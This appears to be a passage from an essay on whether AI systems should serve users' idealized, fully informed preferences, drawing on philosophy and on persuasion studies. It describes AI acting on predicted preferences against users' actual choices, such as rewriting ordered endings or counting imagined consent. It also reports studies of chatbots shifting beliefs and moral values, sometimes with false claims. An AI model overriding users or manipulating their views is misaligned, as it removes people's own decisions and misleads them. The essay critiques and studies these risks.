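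As with Savage's gambles, consistency does not determine which claim Ana should give up. Her assistant argues for giving up the first and never mentions that she could give up one of the others instead.

### Alignment as the end of reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, uses reflective equilibrium to define what an AI system should aim at. According to the paper, people answer questions about their values badly because they have biases, they lack expertise, and some questions need more thought than anybody can give them. The right answer may also depend on a community's customs, as with the question of how much of a stranger's investment it is decent to return. Irving and Askell still believe that a right answer exists. They suppose that a person has had their biases pointed out, has been given all the knowledge in the world and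 can think for as long as they like. An aligned system would act on "the answer they give then".

This definition requires much more than Rawls's description does. A person with few facts could bring their beliefs into harmony in an afternoon, but the definition also requires full information and unlimited time.

Irving and Askell have doubts about their own definition. They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, and they cite Sugden's criticism of the idea that each of us contains a perfectly rational agent. They also expect people to keep disagreeing no matter how much they reflect. They suggest that in such cases an AI system should recognize the disagreement, then either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or wait for people to deliberate further. In Ana's case, a developer could similarly leave out a mark that depends on an unsettled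 question.

Since nobody can reach the ideal, the paper proposes to approximate it through debate. Two AI agents defend different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where you should go on vacation, and one agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. You might not have thought of either point, but you can follow both. If the agents are good at predicting which debates they would win, one short debate can stand in for all the longer ones they might have had.

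The agents' arguments here are all about means, because you want a pleasant trip throughout. Whether debate works as well for ends depends on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Judges who drop a bias once someone reveals it will reach better conclusions than they could alone, but judges who like hearing their biases confirmed will reward debaters for confirming them. They guess that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability. For factual questions, researchers could look for that threshold by testing judges on problems with known answers. They can't test judges this way on whether hopeful endings are dishonest, because they would first need to know which verdict a good judge should reach.

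### Predicting where reflection leads

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, an AI system would predict the outcome of people's reflection without waiting for them to reflect. For a single person, the AI would first build a model that predicts the person's decisions. It would then separate the person's beliefs from what they want, replace false beliefs with more accurate ones, and use the model to simulate further deliberation. Replacing one belief is enough for the man who mistook petrol for gin, but for Ana the AI also has to simulate her thinking about hope and honesty, and its prediction may depend on which arguments the simulated Ana hears.

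An ideal-advisor theory is an account of what makes something good for people, while extrapolated volition is meant to estimate what they value. Like an opinion poll, the estimate can therefore be useful without being exactly right.

A poll, however, can be judged against the election result. If every sensible way of extrapolating Ana's preferences led to the same view of hopeful endings, a developer could treat that view as what the methods approximate. If they led to different views, the developer would need some further reason to call one more accurate than the others.

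### Choosing how to reflect

Some people drawn to these theories worry that the results will differ depending on the order in which a person learns things. Suppose Ana reads a memoir by a man whose cheerful childhood books left him unprepared for a war, and then a study of how stories help sick children cope. The memoir may convince her that false comfort does harm, so she reads the study with suspicion. If she reads the study first, she may regard the man in the memoir as an unlucky exception. Full information doesn't settle which view to use, because she has read both documents either way. More time to think might make the two possible views more alike or more different.

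Still, hardly any version of Ana would come to want a children's book that teaches cruelty, however she reflected. A developer can rely on conclusions like this, which many ways of reflecting lead to, and admit that reflection can lead to different answers on other questions.

When the routes lead to different conclusions, someone has to choose between them, and that choice already involves values. Letting Ana choose may not solve the problem, because she may have no settled view about how to reflect, or she may favor a poor method, such as reading only authors she agrees with. We can't rule out that method by saying she would reject it if she reflected properly, because "properly" is what we are trying to define.

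Looking for a method that Ana would endorse after going through it doesn't help. She would probably be grateful to an assistant that turned her against hopeful books, but she might be just as grateful to one that made her sentimental about them. Almost any process that changes a person's values can pass this test, because the person judges the process by the values it gave them.

The theories may also give Ana the wrong task. She is supposed to work out what a better-informed Ana would want, which assumes that the answer already exists. But she could have every relevant fact and argument in front of her and still feel torn. She would then have no more information to consult and would have to decide. Villiger's example of someone who commits to medicine over philosophy suggests that people settle some of their ends this way. When they do, an assistant that claims to have discovered the answer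 in advance is making the decision for them.

### Small steps

Christiano trusted a few hours of reflection more than a very long period of it, and a similar idea partly answers these problems. A person can make one modest improvement, such as getting some sleep or hearing the other side, and then let their slightly improved self choose the next one. We don't need to specify the perfect method at the start, because each step only has to be one that the person taking it would trust. The early steps need little philosophical defense, since most people would rather make an important decision rested than exhausted. This approach also doesn't require anyone to claim that the end result is good by definition.

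People who defend this approach concede that it works only for a while. Once the obvious faults are gone, the person must choose among several reasonable ways to continue, and the earlier problems return. Even the simplest steps are not value-neutral, because people have conflicting wants and any change in conditions favors some wants over others. If Ana is angry about comforting lies told to children, a good night's sleep may calm her, but it may also make her care less about something that deserved her anger. In a group, an early step can change which members have the most influence over later ones.

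A person can also approve of each change in her preferences without approving of the overall change. Suppose Ana wants a book that scores at least 7 out of 10 for hope. In each of eight conversations, her assistant persuades her to accept half a point less, and each time she looks back and finds the last change sensible. She ends up with a minimum of 3, which she would have refused at the start. A developer could guard against this by comparing each new minimum with her original minimum as well as the previous one, but then a series of good arguments could not change her mind much either.

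Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, limits the distance more strictly. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he points out that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea is not thinking about their taste in music, but would if asked. Armstrong imagines short interventions, such as a friend's question or an email, that each lead a person to picture a situation and judge it. An AI system would estimate the person's response to each of a vast number of these interventions over perhaps a week, always treating the intervention as the first of that week. This should keep the response close to the person's initial reaction and give the AI little power to change their values.

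Some of the questions would be new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this the "very first tentative step" of coherent extrapolated volition, because the person faces a new problem without becoming smarter or turning into someone else.

Armstrong expects the answers to contradict one another, depending on the wording and timing of the questions. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, he said they do a bit of both. He thinks the pattern of contradictions is itself informative. The same reader worried that someone might answer at random and later invent reasons to stand by the answer. Armstrong replied that this doesn't matter for his proposal, because nobody is asked the questions and an AI only estimates the answers. In assisted evaluation, though,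 Ana does hear the argument about hopeful endings, and her assistant can't undo that to learn what she would have said without it.

### How far a conversation can move people

This would matter less if people rarely changed their minds after talking to an AI system. Irving and Askell called for social scientists to study how people respond to arguments, and researchers have since run very large experiments on political persuasion.

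*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the policy again. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, left people 11.8 points closer to its side than a control group. A month after an earlier experiment in the series, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

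The researchers gave the models different persuasion strategies. Offering facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

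The claims became less accurate as their number grew. When the March 2025 model followed the information strategy, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In another test, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and had open-source models send whichever reply scored highest. The models became 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims, and probably wasn't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

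In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching.

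People in these conversations could hardly tell accurate information from inaccurate. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These results make Irving's ideal of help that only informs look less neutral. Supplying many relevant facts was the most effective way to persuade, so an assistant can change Ana's mind about hope without flattery, emotional appeals or an explicit recommendation. However, the models in these experiments had instructions to take a side and could choose facts that supported it. An assistant that looked for facts on both sides might shift people's views less, or shift different people's views in different directions.

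### Whether the change was an improvement

Most political questions have no agreed answer to check against, so a shift of twelve points could mean that people had learned something or that the AI had talked them out of a sound opinion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conspiracy theories, where it is usually clear which shifts are improvements. Across four experiments, nearly 4,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued for or against it. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were rated false.

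In the first experiment, an AI arguing against a theory lowered participants' belief in it by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference in the size of these effects was not statistically significant. Participants still rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and its arguments as better, so their sense of having learned something was a poor guide to whether they had learned anything.

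Costello and colleagues also found that after a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In another experiment, they told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Its power to promote the theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. But the AI still raised belief by 4.6 points, even though only 5.9% of its claims were plainly false. An assistant that keeps almost entirely to the truth can apparently still mislead people, perhaps by choosing which truths to mention.

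An instruction to be truthful helps with conspiracy theories because the facts favor one side, but it would help less with a question about values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, arguing for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

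Both kinds of argument moved ratings in the intended direction. Among the 26 people with data in every condition, ratings in the strict conversations rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. In the lenient conversations they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same. The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, so some of the change could have occurred simply because extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, but their only evidence is that people found both chatbots equally likable and convincing.

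If a process could have moved someone in either direction, that is some reason to doubt that it gave them insight. Suppose Ana's assistant could have argued her into loving hopeful endings as easily as into rejecting them. Her new view is then better evidence of which side the assistant chose than of anything about hope. But it would be too strict to reject every view formed this way. Children come to love whichever songs their families sing, and nobody thinks they should give up this love because other songs would have had the same effect.

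How long a change of opinion lasts is not a simple test of whether it was an improvement either. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer who trains a system on ratings given right after a conversation may therefore be using opinions that won't last. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and the shifts in the moral study lasted at least two weeks, though no one has shown that they were improvements.

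User approval is no better as a test. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. One category covers value judgments that are not authentic to the person making them, such as when someone who cares about a forest gives in, under unnoticed pressure from an AI, to the view that economic needs should come first. Severe cases of any kind were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

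Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion, because conversations often don't reveal what users value or what they go on to do. They did find some users who sent AI-drafted messages and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Where users express no regret, a change of mind is harder to classify. The person in their example might have thought the matter through and decided that the town needed jobs more than trees, and the transcript could look much the same either way.

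### Suggestions without an argument

An assistant can change subjective judgments without arguing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York. The annotators judged, for example, whether a speaker was basing a decision on data. Reasonable people can disagree about such labels, so the researchers had five people label each excerpt and kept the labels that at least three chose.

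On the New York excerpts, only 40% of the language model GPT-4's suggested labels matched the majority's choice when annotators worked without seeing them. When other annotators saw the suggestions first, between 81% and 87% matched. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. They also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. Annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a decision on data when they worked without help, and 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text.

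GPT-4 also appeared to improve, although its labels had not changed. Researchers often score a model by comparing its labels with human ones, using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The agent that writes Ana's novels could appear to improve in the same way if it learned to satisfy an assistant whose opinions its users adopt.

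Schroeder and colleagues do not claim that the unaided labels were correct. The annotators were new to a complicated task, and the suggestions may have taught some of them to do it better. But teaching and undue influence would both bring the labels closer to GPT-4's, so the rise in agreement can't show which occurred.

### The argument about hopeful endings

Ana's assistant could make report (e) easier to assess by separating its factual part from the rest. Researchers could study whether hopeful books leave children less able to cope with disappointment. If such books do, Ana might reject the book out of a concern for its readers that she had all along. Fact-checking can't answer whether a happy ending counts as a promise, or whether an unkept promise in a story is dishonest. The assistant should tell Ana that she can reject the argument by disputing either point.

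The assistant could also give Ana the best case for hopeful endings, at the same length and with about as many claims, because a long one-sided list might persuade her by its length alone. The order of the arguments would still matter, and someone would still have to decide which ones to include and when she has heard enough. If Ana makes these decisions, the assistant has less influence over the result, but she may choose badly.

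With many users, a developer could measure this influence directly. Suppose 300 people have each ordered a hopeful novel, and the developer randomly divides them into three groups of 100. The first group hears no argument and gives its books an average mark of 7. The second hears the case against hopeful endings and gives an average of 5, while the third hears the case in favor and gives an average of 8. Because the groups were random, differences this large would almost certainly come from the arguments, which would mean that the marks depend heavily on what the assistant discusses. If all three averages were close to 7, the developer could use the marks with more confidence.

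All 300 people had asked for hope, so marking a book down for being hopeful would teach the agent that they had asked for something else. The people who marked their books down may have understood something that the others missed, but the experiment would not show which group had the best view of children's books.

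## Whether the informed self can speak for the actual user

A developer might one day be able to predict what Ana would say about her novel if she knew every relevant fact and had thought through every argument. But the actual Ana, who ordered the book, has not said it. She may disagree with the prediction, and may not care what an imaginary, better-informed version of herself wants.

So far, the informed judgment has served as evidence of what the user already had in mind. Someone might go further and let it settle what happens to the book, as Ana's own signature would. Philosophers disagree about whether a decision nobody actually made can have that kind of authority.

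### Whether the informed self is still you

Rosati, who argued that no advisor could appreciate every life open to a person, also asked why anyone should listen to the advisor. Shemmer explains that Rosati assumes full-information theorists want a person's good to be something that can motivate that person. If a person learns that her informed self wants something for her, this should motivate her at least a little, even if the thing itself doesn't appeal to her. But Rosati points out that the person might feel no motivation, because she might insist that the informed self is "not really her".

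Norlin applies this to the person who freely points out her friends' faults. If she lacks her advisor's empathy, she may be unmoved when the advisor wants her to be gentler. Someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with chocolate.

The comparison with a love of chocolate is a little unfair to the advisor, because that love is only a taste, while the advisor has learned something true about the friends. Still, the blunt person could accept that her friends feel hurt and not care, and the advisor would have no further fact to offer her. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted. A survey could answer that, but it wouldn't show whether someone who doesn't care is making a mistake.

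Rosati doubts the force of her own objection. She thinks the informed self doesn't have to be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the informed standpoint "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" a wider view. Ana accepted help because she wanted to know whether her novel would suit twelve-year-olds. An Ana who knew exactly how twelve-year-olds read would speak to that concern, but one who had read so many novels that children's books bored her would not, even though she would know more. Developers could apply this test by asking users, before an assistant tells them anything, what they hope to find out.

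Beaulieu (1997) replies to two of Rosati's other worries in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis on Rosati's argument. The first is that informed-preference theories identify people with their current motives, although people also have ideals about what kind of person to be. An impatient person, for example, may wish she were patient. Beaulieu replies that this wish is also one of the person's motives, so her informed self can take it into account. The second worry is that becoming fully informed would change a person's motives so much that the new judgments would have no authority over her. Beaulieu answers that the changes would be beneficial.

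The reply about ideals seems right, and it helps explain why some imagined improvements feel like our own and others don't. The reply about benefits needs a standard of what counts as beneficial. If the standard is what the informed self would want, the reply is circular, because it assumes the informed self's authority. If the standard is the person's present ideals, the reply works only for changes that those ideals favor.

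Rosati's objection assumes internalism, roughly the view that nothing can make your life better in itself unless you are capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) rejects this assumption in *Internalism about a person's good*, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments for internalism succeeds and that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with the version she considers best. If Sarch is right, your indifference to your advisor doesn't show that the advisor is wrong about your good.

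A standard that counts something as good for a user even if she could never care about it would be little help to a developer who wants to carry out her intentions. Perhaps opera would enrich Ana's life in this way, but an agent that bought her a season ticket for that reason couldn't claim to be doing what she intended.

### What the advisor should want for you

Even if you accept the advisor as yourself, he still has to decide what to recommend. Railton's advisor doesn't just pass on his own wants, because he knows and enjoys things that you don't. Shemmer objects that Railton never explains how the advisor should adjust his wants to suit someone else.

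Suppose John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. We learn from this what John wants, but not what is good for the neighbor. The informed self could be in the same position as John. If he wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the actual person, we would suspect him of wanting that person to suffer rather than conclude that hard work is good for them. The theory relies on the hope that people wish their other selves well, but an advisor could be fully informed and excellent at achieving his own ends without any such goodwill.

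A theorist might tell the advisor to recommend whatever the advisor wants for himself, except things the actual person wouldn't enjoy. For example, the advisor may love fine wine but know that the actual person couldn't taste enough difference to justify the price. Shemmer replies that this rule relies on ideas of pleasure and well-being, which the theory was supposed to explain. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent has the same fault. Being benevolent toward someone means trying to promote their well-being, so the theory would define a person's well-being as whatever an advisor trying to promote it would want for them.

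The same circularity would arise if a developer told an assistant to recommend whatever a kind, informed Ana would recommend, because the assistant would first have to know what is good for Ana. But if the question is only whether the novel matches her order, the order is the standard. An informed Ana who had come to dislike fantasy could still say whether this was the hopeful fantasy novel that the actual Ana requested. She would need to be honest, but not kind. If the order leaves something open, such as where the heroine should live, it can't settle that point, and the problem of adjustment returns.

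### Advice the actual person could accept

Shemmer proposes that the advisor's advice must be reasonable and must respect the actual person's autonomy. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, so he uses a minimal constraint that he thinks most of them could accept. The advisor may not give advice that the actual person could not reasonably accept, even in principle. The person doesn't have to understand the justification themselves, as long as somebody they have good reason to trust could. Shemmer writes that advice failing this test "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition".

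One of his examples is an informed self who has converted to a religion. The available information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. The convert may sincerely want the actual person to convert too, but that wish alone doesn't give the actual person a reason to do so. A warning about petrol in a glass is different, because anyone could test the liquid and the person already wants to stay alive.

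The constraint excludes a great deal. Shemmer argues that if you have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and your informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it, this advisor can't justify recommending vanilla to you. Tasting vanilla caused his preference, but that gives you a reason only if vanilla serves an end you already have or should have. If the advisor says that a mango will give you the same delight you once got from a certain ice cream, he appeals to an end you have, but nobody can check whether the two delights feel alike. Shemmer concludes that the advisor can rely only on your own stable wants, including those you have good reason to adopt, and on information that is public at least in principle.

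Shemmer then shows that this restricted theory conflicts with what most people believe about well-being. Suppose you are in the mood for an action movie, see the latest Bond film and hate it. There was nothing wrong with the film, but watching it made you long for something subtler, and you would have loved a drama. It seems obvious that the drama would have been better for you, but Shemmer thinks no information available beforehand could have justified advising you to see it, since you wanted a good action movie and the Bond film was one.

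In his other, more troubling case, a man despises gay people, and his informed self loses this prejudice after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay companion. Most of us think the man's life would go better if he changed too. But the man would assume that the isolation had driven his informed self mad, and he distrusts everyone who might tell him otherwise. The constraint therefore prevents the advisor from recommending the change. Shemmer leaves readers to choose between giving up the theory and giving up their intuitions.

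Shemmer may be too pessimistic about the film. If a friend had correctly predicted your reaction to the last forty films, you would have good reason to believe the friend's warning about this one, even if neither of you could explain it. An AI system could have a similar record, and other people could check it. Shemmer might answer that the warning matters only because you want to enjoy your evening, and that a theory of well-being can't take enjoyment for granted. That is a problem for the theory, but a movie recommender can ask people whether they want to enjoy the film.

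The constraint looks quite good as a rule for AI assistants. It allows an assistant to tell Ana that her plot contradicts itself, which she or any reader she trusts could confirm. It would forbid the assistant from marking down her book on the grounds that she would come to agree for reasons nobody could explain to her. The constraint's conservatism is also less of a fault here, because an assistant that helps to judge a novel isn't there to reform the user.

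The constraint gets weaker as the work becomes harder to understand. High in a chain of recursive reward modeling, there may be no human who can follow the justification for a verdict. The only candidate for "somebody they have good reason to trust" may then be another AI system. Whether the user could reasonably accept the advice would depend on whether they had good reason to trust that system, and AI-assisted evaluation was supposed to help answer that question.

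### Decisions that nobody made

Isaiah Berlin saw a political danger in treating an improved self as the real one. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he distinguishes between freedom from interference and the freedom to be one's own master. The second kind can lead people to divide themselves into a rational higher self that should rule and a lower self that has to obey. A government can then claim to know what its citizens' higher selves want, and force the citizens to do it in the name of their own freedom.

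Berlin accepts that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good. The error is to add that they have willed it themselves, whether they know it or not, and so aren't being coerced. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

The city-planning AI that believed residents would agree with it "if they knew better" commits this error if it counts their imagined agreement as a vote. A developer makes a milder version of the error if they predict how an informed Ana would mark her novel and record the result in a training dataset as "user's intention", because Ana never made that judgment. A label such as "predicted informed preference" would be accurate, and would show anyone using the data that they still had to justify acting on it.

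Legal and political philosophers discuss the same problem as hypothetical consent, which is consent that a person would have given if asked under certain conditions. Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case against it in a 1973 article on Rawls, who defends principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is worth far more. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday.

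A full-information theorist could object that Monday's seller was ignorant, and that only informed consent counts. But suppose that if you knew everything about the art market, you would sell the painting today because its price is about to collapse. A dealer who knows this still can't take it from your wall and leave a check. The dealer can tell you about the market and make an offer. Dworkin allows that a hypothetical agreement may draw attention to some other argument, for instance that a deal is fair, but that argument then has to stand on its own.

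Enoch criticizes idealization but defends hypothetical consent in some cases. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), he distinguishes two things people value as autonomy: sovereignty, which is roughly having the final say over your own affairs, and non-alienation, which is having a life that fits your deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't replace your final say, because you haven't actually consented, but it may matter to whether what happens to you fits your commitments.

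We care what an unconscious patient would have wanted because, although she can't have the final say, doctors can still avoid treating her in a way that is alien to her. Suppose she has refused blood transfusions all her life for religious reasons. Doctors who respect this are relying on commitments she really has. Now suppose someone argued that she would lose her faith if she knew all the facts, and so would consent to the transfusion. Even doctors who agreed about the facts would be wrong to call this her consent. The further the imagined person moves from the patient's own commitments, the less her agreement can stand in for the patient's.

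Grill's *Respect for what?* offers a compromise between Berlin's strictness and the full-information theories. Grill starts from how hard it is to know what a person wills. Someone may choose one thing while preferring another, and might prefer a third if they lost their false beliefs. Suppose Ana orders a hopeful ending because her sister insisted on one. She would rather have a sad ending, and she would prefer a funny one if she knew more about children. Grill proposes that we respect both people's choices and their preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. This seems sensible for a friend choosing Ana a present. An agent filling her order needs more definite guidance, and it can ask Ana because she is available.

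### Asking the user or predicting the answer

When an assistant has information that might change a user's mind, it can give the user the information and wait for a decision, or it can predict the decision and act on it. The outcomes may be identical, but the user makes a decision only in the first case.

Suppose 1,000 people have ordered hopeful novels, and a system predicts that each of them would prefer a sad ending if they had its information. The prediction is correct for 950 of them. If the system writes all the sad endings without asking, 50 people get a change they would have rejected even when informed, and the other 950 get a book they didn't order, without being told why. If it explains and asks first, the 50 can refuse. Some of the 950 may also refuse, perhaps because they don't want to hear the explanation. They are entitled to refuse a change to their own novels, even one that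 an informed version of themselves would want.

A more accurate system would make fewer unwanted changes, but it wouldn't answer the objection that nobody had agreed to them. But people can agree in advance. When Ana asked for whichever restaurant she would like best if she knew them all, she consented to let the agent act on a prediction. Irving proposes that an AI act without asking once it is confident that an informed person would endorse the step. This is easier to defend if the user has accepted the arrangement, knows roughly what it covers and can undo the results.

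Some prediction is unavoidable, because reward models depend on it and asking about everything would make an agent useless. A prediction can reasonably stand in for an answer the user hasn't given, but using it to replace one the user has given is much harder to justify.

### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies have had to take positions on this because their models advise and act for so many people. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to keep the user's long-term goals in mind. The assistant may not pursue those goals in ways that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant can suggest how to approach the peer, but it must never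 message the peer on its own.

For longer tasks, OpenAI requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The assistant must stay within these limits even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. If a broader scope would give much better results, it should tell the user and seek approval. OpenAI also warns against asking too often, since users who must confirm every trivial step may get used to confirming everything. A user who clicks "yes" without reading has given actual but poor consent, so asking users what they want isn't always better than predicting it.

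These rules would satisfy much of Berlin's concern, but they don't eliminate idealization. OpenAI allows the assistant to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests, as far as it can reasonably infer them, provided that it respects the user's final decision. The assistant should also assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for things like self-actualization, kindness and the pursuit of truth. This is a small theory of what people want beyond what they request, but it serves only as a default for interpreting unclear instructions, and OpenAI forbids the assistant to use it against clear ones. OpenAI has updated the document since then, including in August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to these rules.

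OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the same post, OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Somebody has to decide which hours with a chatbot are beneficial, and that decision can't rest only on how many hours people choose to spend. The company also admits its models don't yet fully behave as it describes.

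Anthropic appeals to reflection more directly. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it accepts that people may rely on Claude for tasks such as coding, but says it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who needs a working program may be happy never to learn how it works, but a student who wants to become a programmer may not be.

Used this way, imagined endorsement affects how the model helps without replacing the user's request. The model would be impersonating the user if it refused to write the program because the user, on reflection, would want to learn programming. It can avoid this by asking whether the user wants an explanation too.

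### Standards that come with a role

Some researchers would rather not base these standards on preferences at all, even informed ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and aligns AI systems with them. They argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean. Ana's ranking of two endings, for instance, doesn't show whether she thinks the lower one is dishonest, cruel or merely dull. They also argue that some values may be impossible to measure on a common scale, and that the standard theory of rational choice provides no way to determine which preferences are acceptable.

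"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. Human professions already work somewhat like this. A copy editor points out that a dead character reappears in chapter twenty, but doesn't turn a hopeful ending into a sad one, even if confident that the author would be grateful after years of reflection. The editor needs to know what copy editors may do, which is far easier to find out than what a fully informed author would want.

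In a post about an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI described its models partly in terms of a role, comparing them to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps users make their own best decisions. But a company that writes such a standard and invites comments has not negotiated it with everyone concerned. If the company claimed that everyone would agree to the standard after enough thought, Dworkin's objection would apply to it too.

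A role also can't replace the user's intentions. Under the rules of copy editing, the editor leaves the author's ending alone, but an assistant can't learn from those rules what kind of ending Ana ordered. The rules are more useful for deciding what the assistant may do with its guesses about her. It may report, ask and suggest, but it may not act as though she had already agreed.

### Which advisors people allow to act

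*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined what people want from an AI advisor and when they will let one act for them. The researchers gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For each dilemma, the researchers worked out which option a participant's values favored. For someone who ranked caring for others above achievement, for example, that was the party.

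Three AI advisors replied to every dilemma. One recommended the favored option for reasons based on the participant's priorities. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant ranked lower, such as strengthening their reputation by attending the party. The third used the participant's priorities to argue for the opposite choice, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself, so the participant should stay home. Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They then considered new tasks without seeing how the advisors would handle them, and could refuse all three advisors.

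| What the advisor would do | Refused all three | Same decision and reasons | Same decision only | Same reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on a dilemma like those shown | No option to refuse | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Advise on a new personal task | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Advise on a new task affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft advice to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Act on a personal task | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
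| Act on a task affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

The last three columns leave out refusals, and the drafting row adds up to 99% because of rounding. When people had read the advice, they most often wanted the advisor that shared their reasons but disagreed with the decision their values favored. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that appeals to what they care about. But the researchers inferred the favored decision from a questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would actually do, so some people may have chosen this advisor because they agreed with its advice. If so, a system that acted on those people's value profiles would have done the opposite of what they wanted.

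When people considered new tasks, they no longer preferred this advisor, and no advisor was a clear favorite for any task. Refusals rose with the advisor's power, from 12% of choices when it would only give advice to 38% when it would act. These two figures are directly comparable because they come from the same six tasks, while the drafting tasks involved different situations. People with stronger priorities among their values were also more likely to refuse advice and drafts, even though their values should be the easiest for an advisor to match.

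In more than a third of the choices about letting an advisor act, participants turned down all three advisors, including one designed to share both their reasons and the decision their values favored. The choices were hypothetical, participants had only just met the advisors, and people may delegate more to a system with a good record. But the refusals are hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI system may act for someone as soon as it knows what they value.
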